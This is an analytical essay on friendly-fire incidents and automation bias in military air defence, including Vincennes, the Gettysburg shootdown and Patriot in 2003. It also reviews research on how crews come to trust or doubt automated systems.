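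Aegis's main computer assigned IFF replies to individual tracks, and it never assigned a Mode 2 reply to Flight 655. Operators could therefore see wrong IFF information on the panel and correct information on their consoles. Fogarty did not establish whether the operator knew that the panel's gate did not follow the selected track. He asked the Navy to find a way to make the gate follow the track, to review its training of IFF operators, and to advise them of the strengths and weaknesses of the panel's settings.

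### A descent that never happened

Four large screens in front of the captain and senior officers showed each track's position, course, speed and label, but could not show altitude as it changed. An officer had to read the altitude from a small text display at a console and compare readings to learn whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, had set his screen to follow the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about aircraft.

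In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, though the petty officer's own console would have shown a steady climb. Rogers's air defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console directly in front of him. He later explained he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

The investigators never fully explained these reports. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or read out ranges that others mistook for altitudes.

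Another possible explanation is a change in the airliner's track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was following the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis switched to that number once it had matched the two tracks. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, a later official history, Rogers then asked about 4474. The crew correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but the computer had by then given that number to a US Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a reanalysis from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines this kind of mix-up as a possible cause.

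Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because the data link never carried two aircraft under one number at the same time. The mix-up was still possible, since a number can be reassigned from one aircraft to another and confuse anyone who remembers the earlier assignment. His timeline includes a track 4474 at 0652 Greenwich time, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. But 4474 left the system within about 40 seconds, by roughly the time the repeated calls of "descending" began. The mix-up could therefore explain a wrong answer to the captain better than it explains those calls.

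The tapes also showed that one supervisor was wrong to remember the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The aircraft did pass through that height as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the recording, investigators might have taken this memory as support for the reported descent.

### People trusted over the machine

Some people on both ships thought the aircraft might be an airliner. On the Vincennes, one officer stood up and told Captain Rogers "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Two of the Sides's crew told Fogarty they had judged it to be a civilian flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, their captain, David Carlson, agreed, but he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis system, had better information, so he did not transmit this assessment. A later U.S. Naval Institute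 case study gives Carlson's view that track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

Carlson trusted another ship's technology more than the situation justified. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite error, trusting what their colleagues said over correct data on their consoles. Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time reported from leaked findings that the men had been blamed rather than the machines. Human error is hard to separate from the system's design here, because the design kept altitude off the screens that the senior officers watched and let a stray code appear beside the wrong aircraft.

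The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the outcome would probably have been the same without them, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was flying straight at a ship in a gunfight and had not answered warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe's argument implies that a better altitude display would probably not have saved the airliner, but he still recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could pick out crucial information. He also noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

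### The night of 21 December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg commanded air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. The ships had barely worked together. The Navy had planned a ten-day joint exercise before the deployment but cut it to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the group.

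The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Marine Corps Times gives the fullest account of the night. The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at around 5 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December. The cruiser's crew had not helped to plan the strikes, and many did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. The air defence plan had gone out without full approval from the air and missile defence commander, and it did not reach every unit.

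Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Ships and aircraft use this data network to share their positions and what they detect, which helps crews recognise friendly jets. Meanwhile, the Houthis retaliated with drones and missiles earlier than expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges.

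As the jets came back to land, the watch changed in the Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and had restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, so when two jets appeared as "unknown", the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

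At 11:25 p.m. the cruiser Gettysburg fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at the first jet, an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the ship fired at a second F/A-18. That crew switched on their afterburners and waited, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

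Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to notice a serious problem, after seeing friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a missile. For almost five minutes, the officer running the staff's watch gave no order to cease or hold fire. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have protected the second jet, but the lack of an order left a third jet at risk. Investigators concluded that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

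### Built that way, or broken

The investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Both had been unreliable for weeks. Sailors quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said that IFF information went stale on the screen, that replies in Mode 5, a newer military form of IFF, failed to appear, and that IFF data did not match data from the network that combines the ships' radar tracks. Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group had left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed.

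Some of the crew therefore knew about the faults, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who had just come on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. To them, a jet without an IFF reply seemed to have failed to identify itself. Link 16 had come back about two hours before the shooting, which may have encouraged the belief that it was working properly.

Both crews misinterpreted information from their equipment, but for different reasons. Fogarty found no technical fault that had contributed to the 1988 shooting. The IFF gate was designed to stay where the operator put it. A crew can learn such a design limit before leaving port, through training and manuals, and engineers can remove it. The Gettysburg's operators could have known how IFF worked and still made the same mistake, because they did not know its condition that night. They needed a fault warning on the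 display, or a colleague to tell them about the fault when the watch changed.

The two kinds of ignorance can overlap. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF problem behind the Gettysburg incident affected ships "across the board". The fighting involved more than 30 American warships and exposed several software defects in Aegis, which the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting since the shooting. The intermittent breakdown that sailors experienced on one ship was therefore partly a design flaw. They could hardly have worked this out from their own consoles. Somebody had to collect reports from many ships and recognise the pattern, much as somebody needed to connect the false tracks in Jordan and Kuwait in 2003.

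The Gettysburg was also the first cruiser of its class to complete a major modernisation, which included its air defence equipment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Nobody has publicly linked the faults to that work, but the crew could not learn about problems with the upgrade from a sister ship that already had it.

### The first accounts

Early reports of a mistaken shooting often come from the people who made the mistake. After the 1988 shooting, the crew of the Vincennes reported that they had "splashed" an F-14, and headquarters passed on the false altitude and IFF code as facts. While Fogarty was still investigating, Defense Department officials said the aircraft had been flying at a speed almost unheard of for an airliner at low altitude, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*. In 2024, Central Command's first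 release on the Gettysburg mentioned the jet that went down but not the two others that the ship had targeted.

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Iran claimed to have shot them down, while American officials attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Ryan notes in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that the officials had not specified the weapon, though many readers would have assumed missiles fired from the ground. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles by mistake. According to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, it was still unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on.

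Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that the Congressional Research Service lists all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses. That is the latest official account, and no full investigation appears to be public. Anyone who cited the incident in its first days as another failure of automated air defence may have been wrong about the weapon. The role of automation, if any, remains unknown.

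On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. President Trump said it could have been hit or had a mechanical problem. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US F-16 crashes near Hormuz, pilot rescued*, an Iranian news agency credited an Iranian air defence system, while Iran's military spokesman said another American F-16 had shot it down. Two days later Central Command announced that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) described the announcement as confirmation of friendly fire. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, noted that Central Command had called the finding preliminary and that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

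### Accident reports as evidence

A good investigation can establish a sequence of events and identify where someone could have interrupted it. The Vincennes tapes make that sequence unusually certain, but the evidence is still incomplete. Analysts could not extract data from the display system, so nobody knows what was displayed on the consoles of Rogers and his closest advisers. Iran did not supply the airliner's flight recorder.

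Investigations usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong, so their reports rarely show how often the same gap in knowledge does no harm. The Gettysburg's sailors described frequent IFF failures, yet the ship is known to have fired on friendly aircraft on only one night. Other ships had the same software problem. Estimating the danger of a crew not knowing about such a fault would require a count of all the watches crews stood without knowing about it, and no such count is public.

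According to the Fogarty report on the 1988 shooting, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio in the month before it, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. These figures count radio warnings, so they don't show how often a crew misidentified an aircraft and then corrected the mistake. An unnamed US official described near friendly-fire incidents in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 as common but gave no number, according to IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026).

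Hindsight affects the verdicts too. Fogarty judged Rogers by what Rogers's crew had told him, found that he had acted prudently, and recommended no discipline for anyone. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg's investigators judged Hodges against the "totality of information available" and found the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Rogers would have been judged more harshly by that standard, because consoles around him showed the correct altitude. Investigators who know that a track was friendly can also pick out the clues that it was. The Gettysburg's crew had to weigh those clues after several hours of defending against real missiles and drones, as Fabey describes in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*.

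Official summaries can shift the emphasis further. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shooting to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up to stop a mistake. Only the longer report mentions the IFF faults.

Redactions limit what outsiders can check. The Navy removed the rules of engagement and many timeline entries from Fogarty's published report. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy released on the same day, and many of its conclusions are missing, including who faced discipline. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands so that they could change their practices.

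## Comparisons of how engineers, crews and commanders share knowledge

After an accident, military boards of inquiry seldom examine how engineers designed a system or whether the engineers ever spoke to its users, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). In the Navy's report on the Vincennes, Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis. Military officers staff most of these boards, and Ding thinks they avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the equipment.

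Ding compares four cases and argues that the causes of many accidents arise years before anyone fires a weapon. American military software usually follows the waterfall model, in which officials finalize the requirements and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the system. Crews comment mainly during the tests at the end.

Ding thinks this sequence makes accidents more likely in three ways. First, controls and displays end up awkward because nobody tried them on real users early enough. Hawley told him that an early Patriot interface was so easy to upset that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Second, developers miss dangers that arise only from how crews use a system in the field. Third, when crews or testers find a fault, it is often too late and too expensive to rework the design. Ding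 cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage, before most users had seen anything.

Ding uses the Patriot failure at Dhahran as an illustration, and it partly supports him. Engineers in closer contact with the batteries would probably have known that some ran for days without a restart. But Ding also writes that a better organised Army could not have prevented the failure. GAO's findings suggest that it could have, because the Patriot Project Office had time to tell crews to restart their systems regularly.

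### Two rival explanations

Scholars had mostly explained military accidents with two older theories. One is normal accident theory, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next before people can step in. Complex systems need people on the spot who understand them to make decisions, but tightly coupled systems need central control because small mishaps spread quickly. No organisation can fully meet both needs, so some accidents are bound to happen. In Ding's example from 1979, training data entered a missile warning computer just as a circuit briefly failed, and the United States began to respond to a nonexistent Soviet nuclear attack.

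High-reliability theory draws on organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as nuclear submarines, air traffic control centres and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Its supporters credit the culture and practices of these organisations, where people defer to whoever knows most about a problem, study their small failures, and move authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Hawley describes their attitude as "intelligent wariness" and does not think Patriot units have it. He adds that several of these organisations had to create subcultures that often put them at odds with the rest of their service.

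The theories direct an investigator to different people and different years:

| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose actions matter most | The military units that operate the system | The military units that operate the system | Contractors and senior procurement officials |
| When the important decisions occur | During design and in service | In service, especially in training and daily operations | Often a decade or more earlier, when officials set requirements |
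| How software contributes | It makes the system more complex and tightly coupled | Crews lack the training to manage it | Developers built it without users' feedback |
| What sets off the accident | Unexpected interactions between parts | Mistakes that a crew fails to contain | Foreseeable faults that nobody fixed |

Ding tests his theory against the others in two steps. He looks for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and that training could not have fixed. He then asks whether the development process also created the conditions that cause accidents according to the other two theories, for instance by giving crews a needlessly complicated system. He deliberately picked accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the rival theories. His sources include declassified documents, an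 old online forum on computer risks, and interviews with contractors and officials.

### Three accidents and an airlift

The crew of the Vincennes reported that Flight 655 was descending when it was climbing. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, had pushed for the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Unlike most of the other developers, he had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about the indicator, but the display went to sea without it. By his account, RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and Navy officers then came for a single meeting of a few hours.

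This is the most direct link Ding finds between a decision in development and an error in combat, though it depends partly on Jaffe's memory of an old argument. The petty officer who called out the descent also had correct altitude figures on a console, so an indicator beside them might have made no difference. Some writers blame the false report on Aegis giving the airliner a new track number, which looks more like a normal accident. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this and added an alert.

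Ding's evidence on the 2003 Patriot shootings concerns known faults, such as the weakness of IFF. Operational testers had found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. He concedes that the false missile track in the F/A-18 shooting fits normal accident theory better, because few people could have predicted how the radars would interact. He argues against high-reliability theory that more experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Officers of a battery south of Karbala did hold fire, which weakens that argument, though they had longer to decide.

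The third accident was the 2017 collision of the US destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's navigation system had touch screens instead of the mechanical throttles used on older ships. Its technical documentation was poor, and the captain, who did not understand some of the automated functions, had grown used to running it in a backup mode. That mode removed built-in safeguards and let crew at different stations take over the steering. This workaround added to the danger, whereas high-reliability theorists see an experienced operator's freedom to work around procedures as a protection. They could fairly point out that the crew was exhausted and badly trained on the system. Ding stresses that the Navy had not consulted its own human factors specialists about the modernisation. When the Navy surveyed crews after the collision, nine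 years after announcing the contract, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding's last case is a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force helped fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. It scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that builds programs in short cycles and has users try each version. When the surge in flights overloaded the planning tool, Kessel Run's engineers made several fixes within 12 hours. They rehearsed the changes on a separate copy of the tool while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. Lockheed Martin had won the contract for an earlier programme for the same kind of software in 2006, but a decade later that programme still had little contact with users.

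### What the four cases can support

Ding's comparison leaves out systems that contractors built by the waterfall model and that caused no accidents, of which there must be many. If most American military software was built this way, the waterfall model would appear in the history of nearly every accident, whether or not it made accidents more likely. Measuring its effect would require accident rates for systems built by each method. Ding thinks long-term studies of the newer method may become feasible because the US military is moving large systems, including Aegis, towards continuous development.

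The Kabul airlift cannot fill this gap, because Kessel Run's software planned flights and did not have to tell friend from enemy in seconds. A mistake might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which is serious but different from shooting it down. Ding acknowledges that this case covers only one mission, and he doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command and control. All four of his cases are American because he could not get comparable interviews and archives elsewhere.

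The three theories are also more compatible than the comparison implies. Hawley is one of Ding's main sources of evidence against the waterfall model, but he also calls the Patriot shootings "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense and wants air defence units to behave more like high-reliability organisations. A detailed case study can establish that a decision in development contributed to an accident, but the Patriot and McCain cases involved both poor training and design flaws, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

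### Why crews' knowledge rarely reaches designers

Hawley's "irreversible waterfall" describes the same development sequence from inside the Army. Information from later stages does not get back to earlier ones, partly because programme offices answer mainly for schedule and cost, and a redesign causes delay and adds cost. A harder problem is that nobody can reliably predict whether people will be able to work with an automated system, so designers have to build a prototype and watch expert users struggle with it. The usual process allows this only near the end.

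Even when problems surface, officials often treat them as minor. Hawley reviewed 20 years of Patriot assessments and found early signs of the difficulties that crews had in 2003. Officials had usually dismissed these signs as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and the Army never addressed most of them. Hawley's own professional community, the specialists who were supposed to fit the system to its soldiers, raised no alarm. They kept assessing Patriot with questionnaires and checks of the controls and displays, as if it were still operated manually.

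Even a waterfall development process should pass test findings on to the crews. According to Hawley, Patriot's test findings on misclassified tracks did not reach operator training, tactics or the units' standing procedures. Crews kept believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. A more flexible process might have led engineers to fix the fault, but the Army could have warned its crews under the process it had.

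Lessons did not pass between services either. Human factors specialists had widely discussed the Vincennes incident, and Patriot had much in common with the ship's Aegis system, but Hawley found no mention of the incident in the corresponding Patriot documents.

Late feedback can stop a project. In the 1990s the US civil aviation authority abandoned a new air traffic control system after spending more than $3.5 billion, because controllers were reluctant to accept it and tests cast doubt on its reliability. Patriot's operators had less leverage because they were soldiers who used what the Army issued. Hawley notes that routine personnel moves also took them out of the control station before they became truly proficient. Operators who leave that early have little time to learn the system's limits or report them.

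### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The owners of a finished system still have to choose how far to trust it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), compares how the US Army ran Patriot with how the US Navy ran Aegis. In their most automatic settings, both systems launch missiles unless a person intervenes.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Training emphasised drills, and Hawley writes that before the Iraq war it aimed more to certify crews for duty than to develop their skill. A soldier could therefore be certified without having practised the ambiguous cases in which the software was weakest. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army had built in a "bias towards the system". In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

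The Navy put more people between detecting a target and firing on it. Several qualified officers and sailors on an Aegis ship work to identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic setting. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment "may be functioning improperly". It told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to examine an unidentified contact, but to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Kahn and colleagues call the Navy's approach a "bias towards the human". They use the Vincennes, whose crew believed one another over their consoles, to show that this approach also has dangers.

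The comparison overstates the case for Aegis on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but according to the Navy's investigation, it could not do so.

Equipment may also explain some of the difference between the services. Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities, removing false tracks and firing, and can limit the queries to a chosen area. A Navy captain could therefore automate the routine steps and keep the dangerous ones manual, while a Patriot commander had a cruder choice because the system's automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing. Patriot crews in 2003 also expected ballistic missiles, which left less time for several people to discuss a track.

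Kahn and colleagues published their study in November 2024, a month before the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. The operators on watch assumed that IFF was working, without the scepticism that the 1991 manual recommended. Their error resembled the Army's in 2003, even though the Navy is supposedly biased towards relying on people. The manual's fallback rule, to treat a silent contact as an enemy when time is short, would also have encouraged this error.

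The McCain collision fits the Navy's reputation better. The ship's captain distrusted the automation enough to avoid using it, and so lost its safeguards.

After 2003 the Army tried out a fire coordination centre for Patriot battalions, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage an engagement. It borrowed the idea from the Navy, whose Aegis cruiser crews fight the ship from a similar room. According to Hawley, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them remained "all-too-frequent" in the trial. But the soldiers had been so badly trained on the new software that the trial could not fairly test whether the centre helped.

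### Faults and fixes in Ukraine

Ukraine's wartime approach to weapons development is close to the opposite of the waterfall. *User Innovation in Military Drone Development* (Berthelsen and Hartmann, 2026), which draws on press coverage and analysts' reports on Ukraine's drones from 2022 to mid-2025, describes a "tight loop" between soldiers and manufacturers. Many Ukrainian drone battalions have a workshop of ten to twelve technicians. If Russian jamming blocks a radio frequency, the unit can often change frequencies or tactics within hours. Soldiers report faults to factories over Signal and Telegram, and manufacturers send engineers to the front to see how their products perform. Some manufacturers also train the crews. Current or former soldiers founded many of the successful new companies.

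Other accounts report similar speed. Just Security describes engineers who work alongside combat units, receive live performance data and send back modified systems. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes that development cycles that usually take years have shrunk to weeks or even days. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, interviewed soldiers, commanders and developers and found that new ways of stopping drones consistently began in the units, often before formal procurement could respond.

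Patriot now benefits from some of this feedback. Several software updates followed soon after heavy combat use in Ukraine, according to an American defence editor cited in *Ukraine's experience in war significantly improves Patriot air defence system* (Khrystoforov, 2025). A Ukrainian general told Roaten, in *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*, that the manufacturers are also working with Ukraine to counter Russian missiles that fly on altered trajectories.

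The Russian changes show how quickly knowledge about a weapon can go out of date. According to *Iskander*, from the British think tank RUSI, the interception rate against Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles in areas defended by Patriot fell to 15 per cent in 2024, recovered briefly in mid-2025, and then declined again. RUSI urges caution with such averages, but a commander who relied on Patriot's earlier results could have badly overestimated its protection a year later, even if the battery had not changed.

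Speed has put soldiers at risk. Berthelsen and Hartmann note that in the early, largely uncoordinated phase of the war, soldiers used faulty systems in critical situations, with high casualties. They also raise the possibility that Ukraine skipped legal reviews of new weapons. These failures complicate Ding's argument, because they happened even though users were involved from the start. Engineers learn about faults from users, but someone still has to look for faults before a crew's life depends on the equipment.

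Sometimes crews build and test their own weapons. The Pioneer's *How Ukraine's front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* describes soldiers of the 127th Brigade testing their home-made interceptor drones for flaws while they wait for Russian attack drones. Because the same few people build, test and use the drones, almost no knowledge has to be passed between groups. However, builders who overlooked a danger in the design may overlook it again in the test unless someone from outside also checks.

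This evidence does not show how often quick fixes introduce new faults. Berthelsen and Hartmann warn that failed inventions rarely reach the press, so the record makes soldiers' experiments look safer and more effective than they were. They also doubt that other armies could easily copy the arrangement. Ukraine drafted large numbers of software developers and engineers, and it tolerates a lack of standardisation that would cause problems for an alliance. Its open channels are also a security risk, because a message to a factory about where a weapon fails would be just as useful to the enemy. Most of the record concerns cheap drones. A bad modification to a small attack drone may waste the drone and lose the target, but a bad update to Patriot could bring down a friendly aircraft.

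### What crews know after an update

Each fix also changes a weapon that its crew had already learned to use. Ukraine approved more than 500 new types of domestically made weapons and equipment in 2024, according to Berthelsen and Hartmann. The analyst Kateryna Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukrainians speak of a "zoo" of technologies, and that one soldier may have ten software systems on a phone or tablet. Even if only a few change in a given month, the soldier has to find out which ones and whether the changes matter.

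Software that recognises targets needs constant updating because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. An operator who has heard only the best figure will expect twice the usual range. Developers also train the software on data from particular sectors of the front and particular types of drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. When a unit moves to another sector, a familiar drone may therefore recognise targets less well, although its controls look the same. The same article puts operator training for some of these systems at about 30 minutes, which leaves little time to explain where they fail.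 Kostiuk and colleagues found that human operators keep control of lethal decisions, which limits the consequences for now.

Civilian manufacturers have sometimes changed automation without explaining the change well. Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added software to help keep the 737 Max stable but did not properly tell pilots about it. Two crashes killed 346 people, and investigators found that the pilots had not responded to the software's errors as Boeing had assumed they would. In 2023, Tesla sent two million cars a safety update for its driver assistance system, with a written summary that owners could skip. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who first used a capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. A weapon crew could similarly carry its trust over to a new version that looks like the old one.

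## Experiments and training studies on how people learn a system's limits

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified aircraft in an experiment with help from advisers that were sometimes wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm less than half as often as the public did. Experiments can also count how often people rightly overrule a system, whereas accident investigators mostly study cases where someone trusted one too much.

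### Cadets, the public and a fallible adviser

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They judged by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

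After a participant's first answer, a supposed teammate usually made a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether its recommendation was right.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. The public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 per cent of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The totals behind both percentages appear to include rounds in which the algorithm was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, they estimated rates of about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets.

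They also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1 per cent of rounds for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. This result is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets are about twice what that rule should leave. The totals roughly match the number of easier rounds in which the algorithm gave any advice. If half of that advice was correct, participants kept their first answer after about nine in ten correct recommendations, and many of those answers were probably already right.

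The cadets knew more about AI. About 14 per cent of them answered both questions of a short AI quiz correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the 9,000 people in the original public survey. But only being a cadet predicted whether a participant followed wrong advice. Background in AI, trust in AI and accuracy in the practice rounds did not. Kahn and colleagues think military education is probably the reason but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022, and the cadets answered three years later for a little course credit. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Many members of the public may therefore not have understood the task or tried hard at it.

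The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they heard about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had finished its testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. This habit is useful in a future commander if information about testing indicates how reliable a system is. In the experiment it did not, because the researchers made both advisers wrong equally often.

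The design also favoured participants who stuck to their first answers. The question had two possible answers and the advice was right only about half the time, so the best strategy was to ignore the advice. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public, which made them look well calibrated. If the advice had been accurate, the same reluctance would have led them to miss correct answers.

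The public sample came from a larger experiment in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the over-reliance to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge think they understand AI but can't yet recognise its limits. The analysis of the cadets tested only for a straight-line effect of AI background, so it could have missed a curve like this one.

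If the curve also applies to knowledge of a particular weapon, a very short course could do harm by making suspicious operators overconfident. This is a guess, since Horowitz and Kahn measured general background in AI, but it is a reason to worry about courses like the 30-minute ones for some of Ukraine's AI-guided drones.

### Telling users how often a system errs, and why

Telling users why a system makes errors can increase their trust in it even when that trust is misplaced. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained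 why it might err. Students who were given the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

The explanation raised the students' trust in the aid without helping them judge when it was right, possibly because people worry less about an error once they think they understand it. A Patriot crew could learn that the software sometimes mistakes a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and only feel better informed. This knowledge would help them only if they could recognise such a track on the screen and had another way to check it.

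In a 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs prompted users to question the system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or hard to follow could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

How a display presents an aid's reliability also affects how people use the aid. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments for the Canadian military on aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe. Participants' trust in the aids often didn't match the aids' actual reliability, but it still guided how they used them. In the third experiment, showing reliability with a graphic that visibly degraded improved participants' sensitivity, a measure of how well people distinguish one kind of case from another. Participants also relied on the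 aid more appropriately when reliability was combined with the aid's other output than when the two were shown separately, which matters because a soldier with a few seconds to decide may never look at a second display.

Operators may need to know more than a system's overall error rate. After the 2003 shootings, the Army Research Laboratory published a series of reports on Patriot crews. One of them, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), reviews research in which people coped with imperfect automation if they knew beforehand what kinds of errors it made and why. The research also suggested that an aid that is right less than about 75 per cent of the time is worse than no aid.

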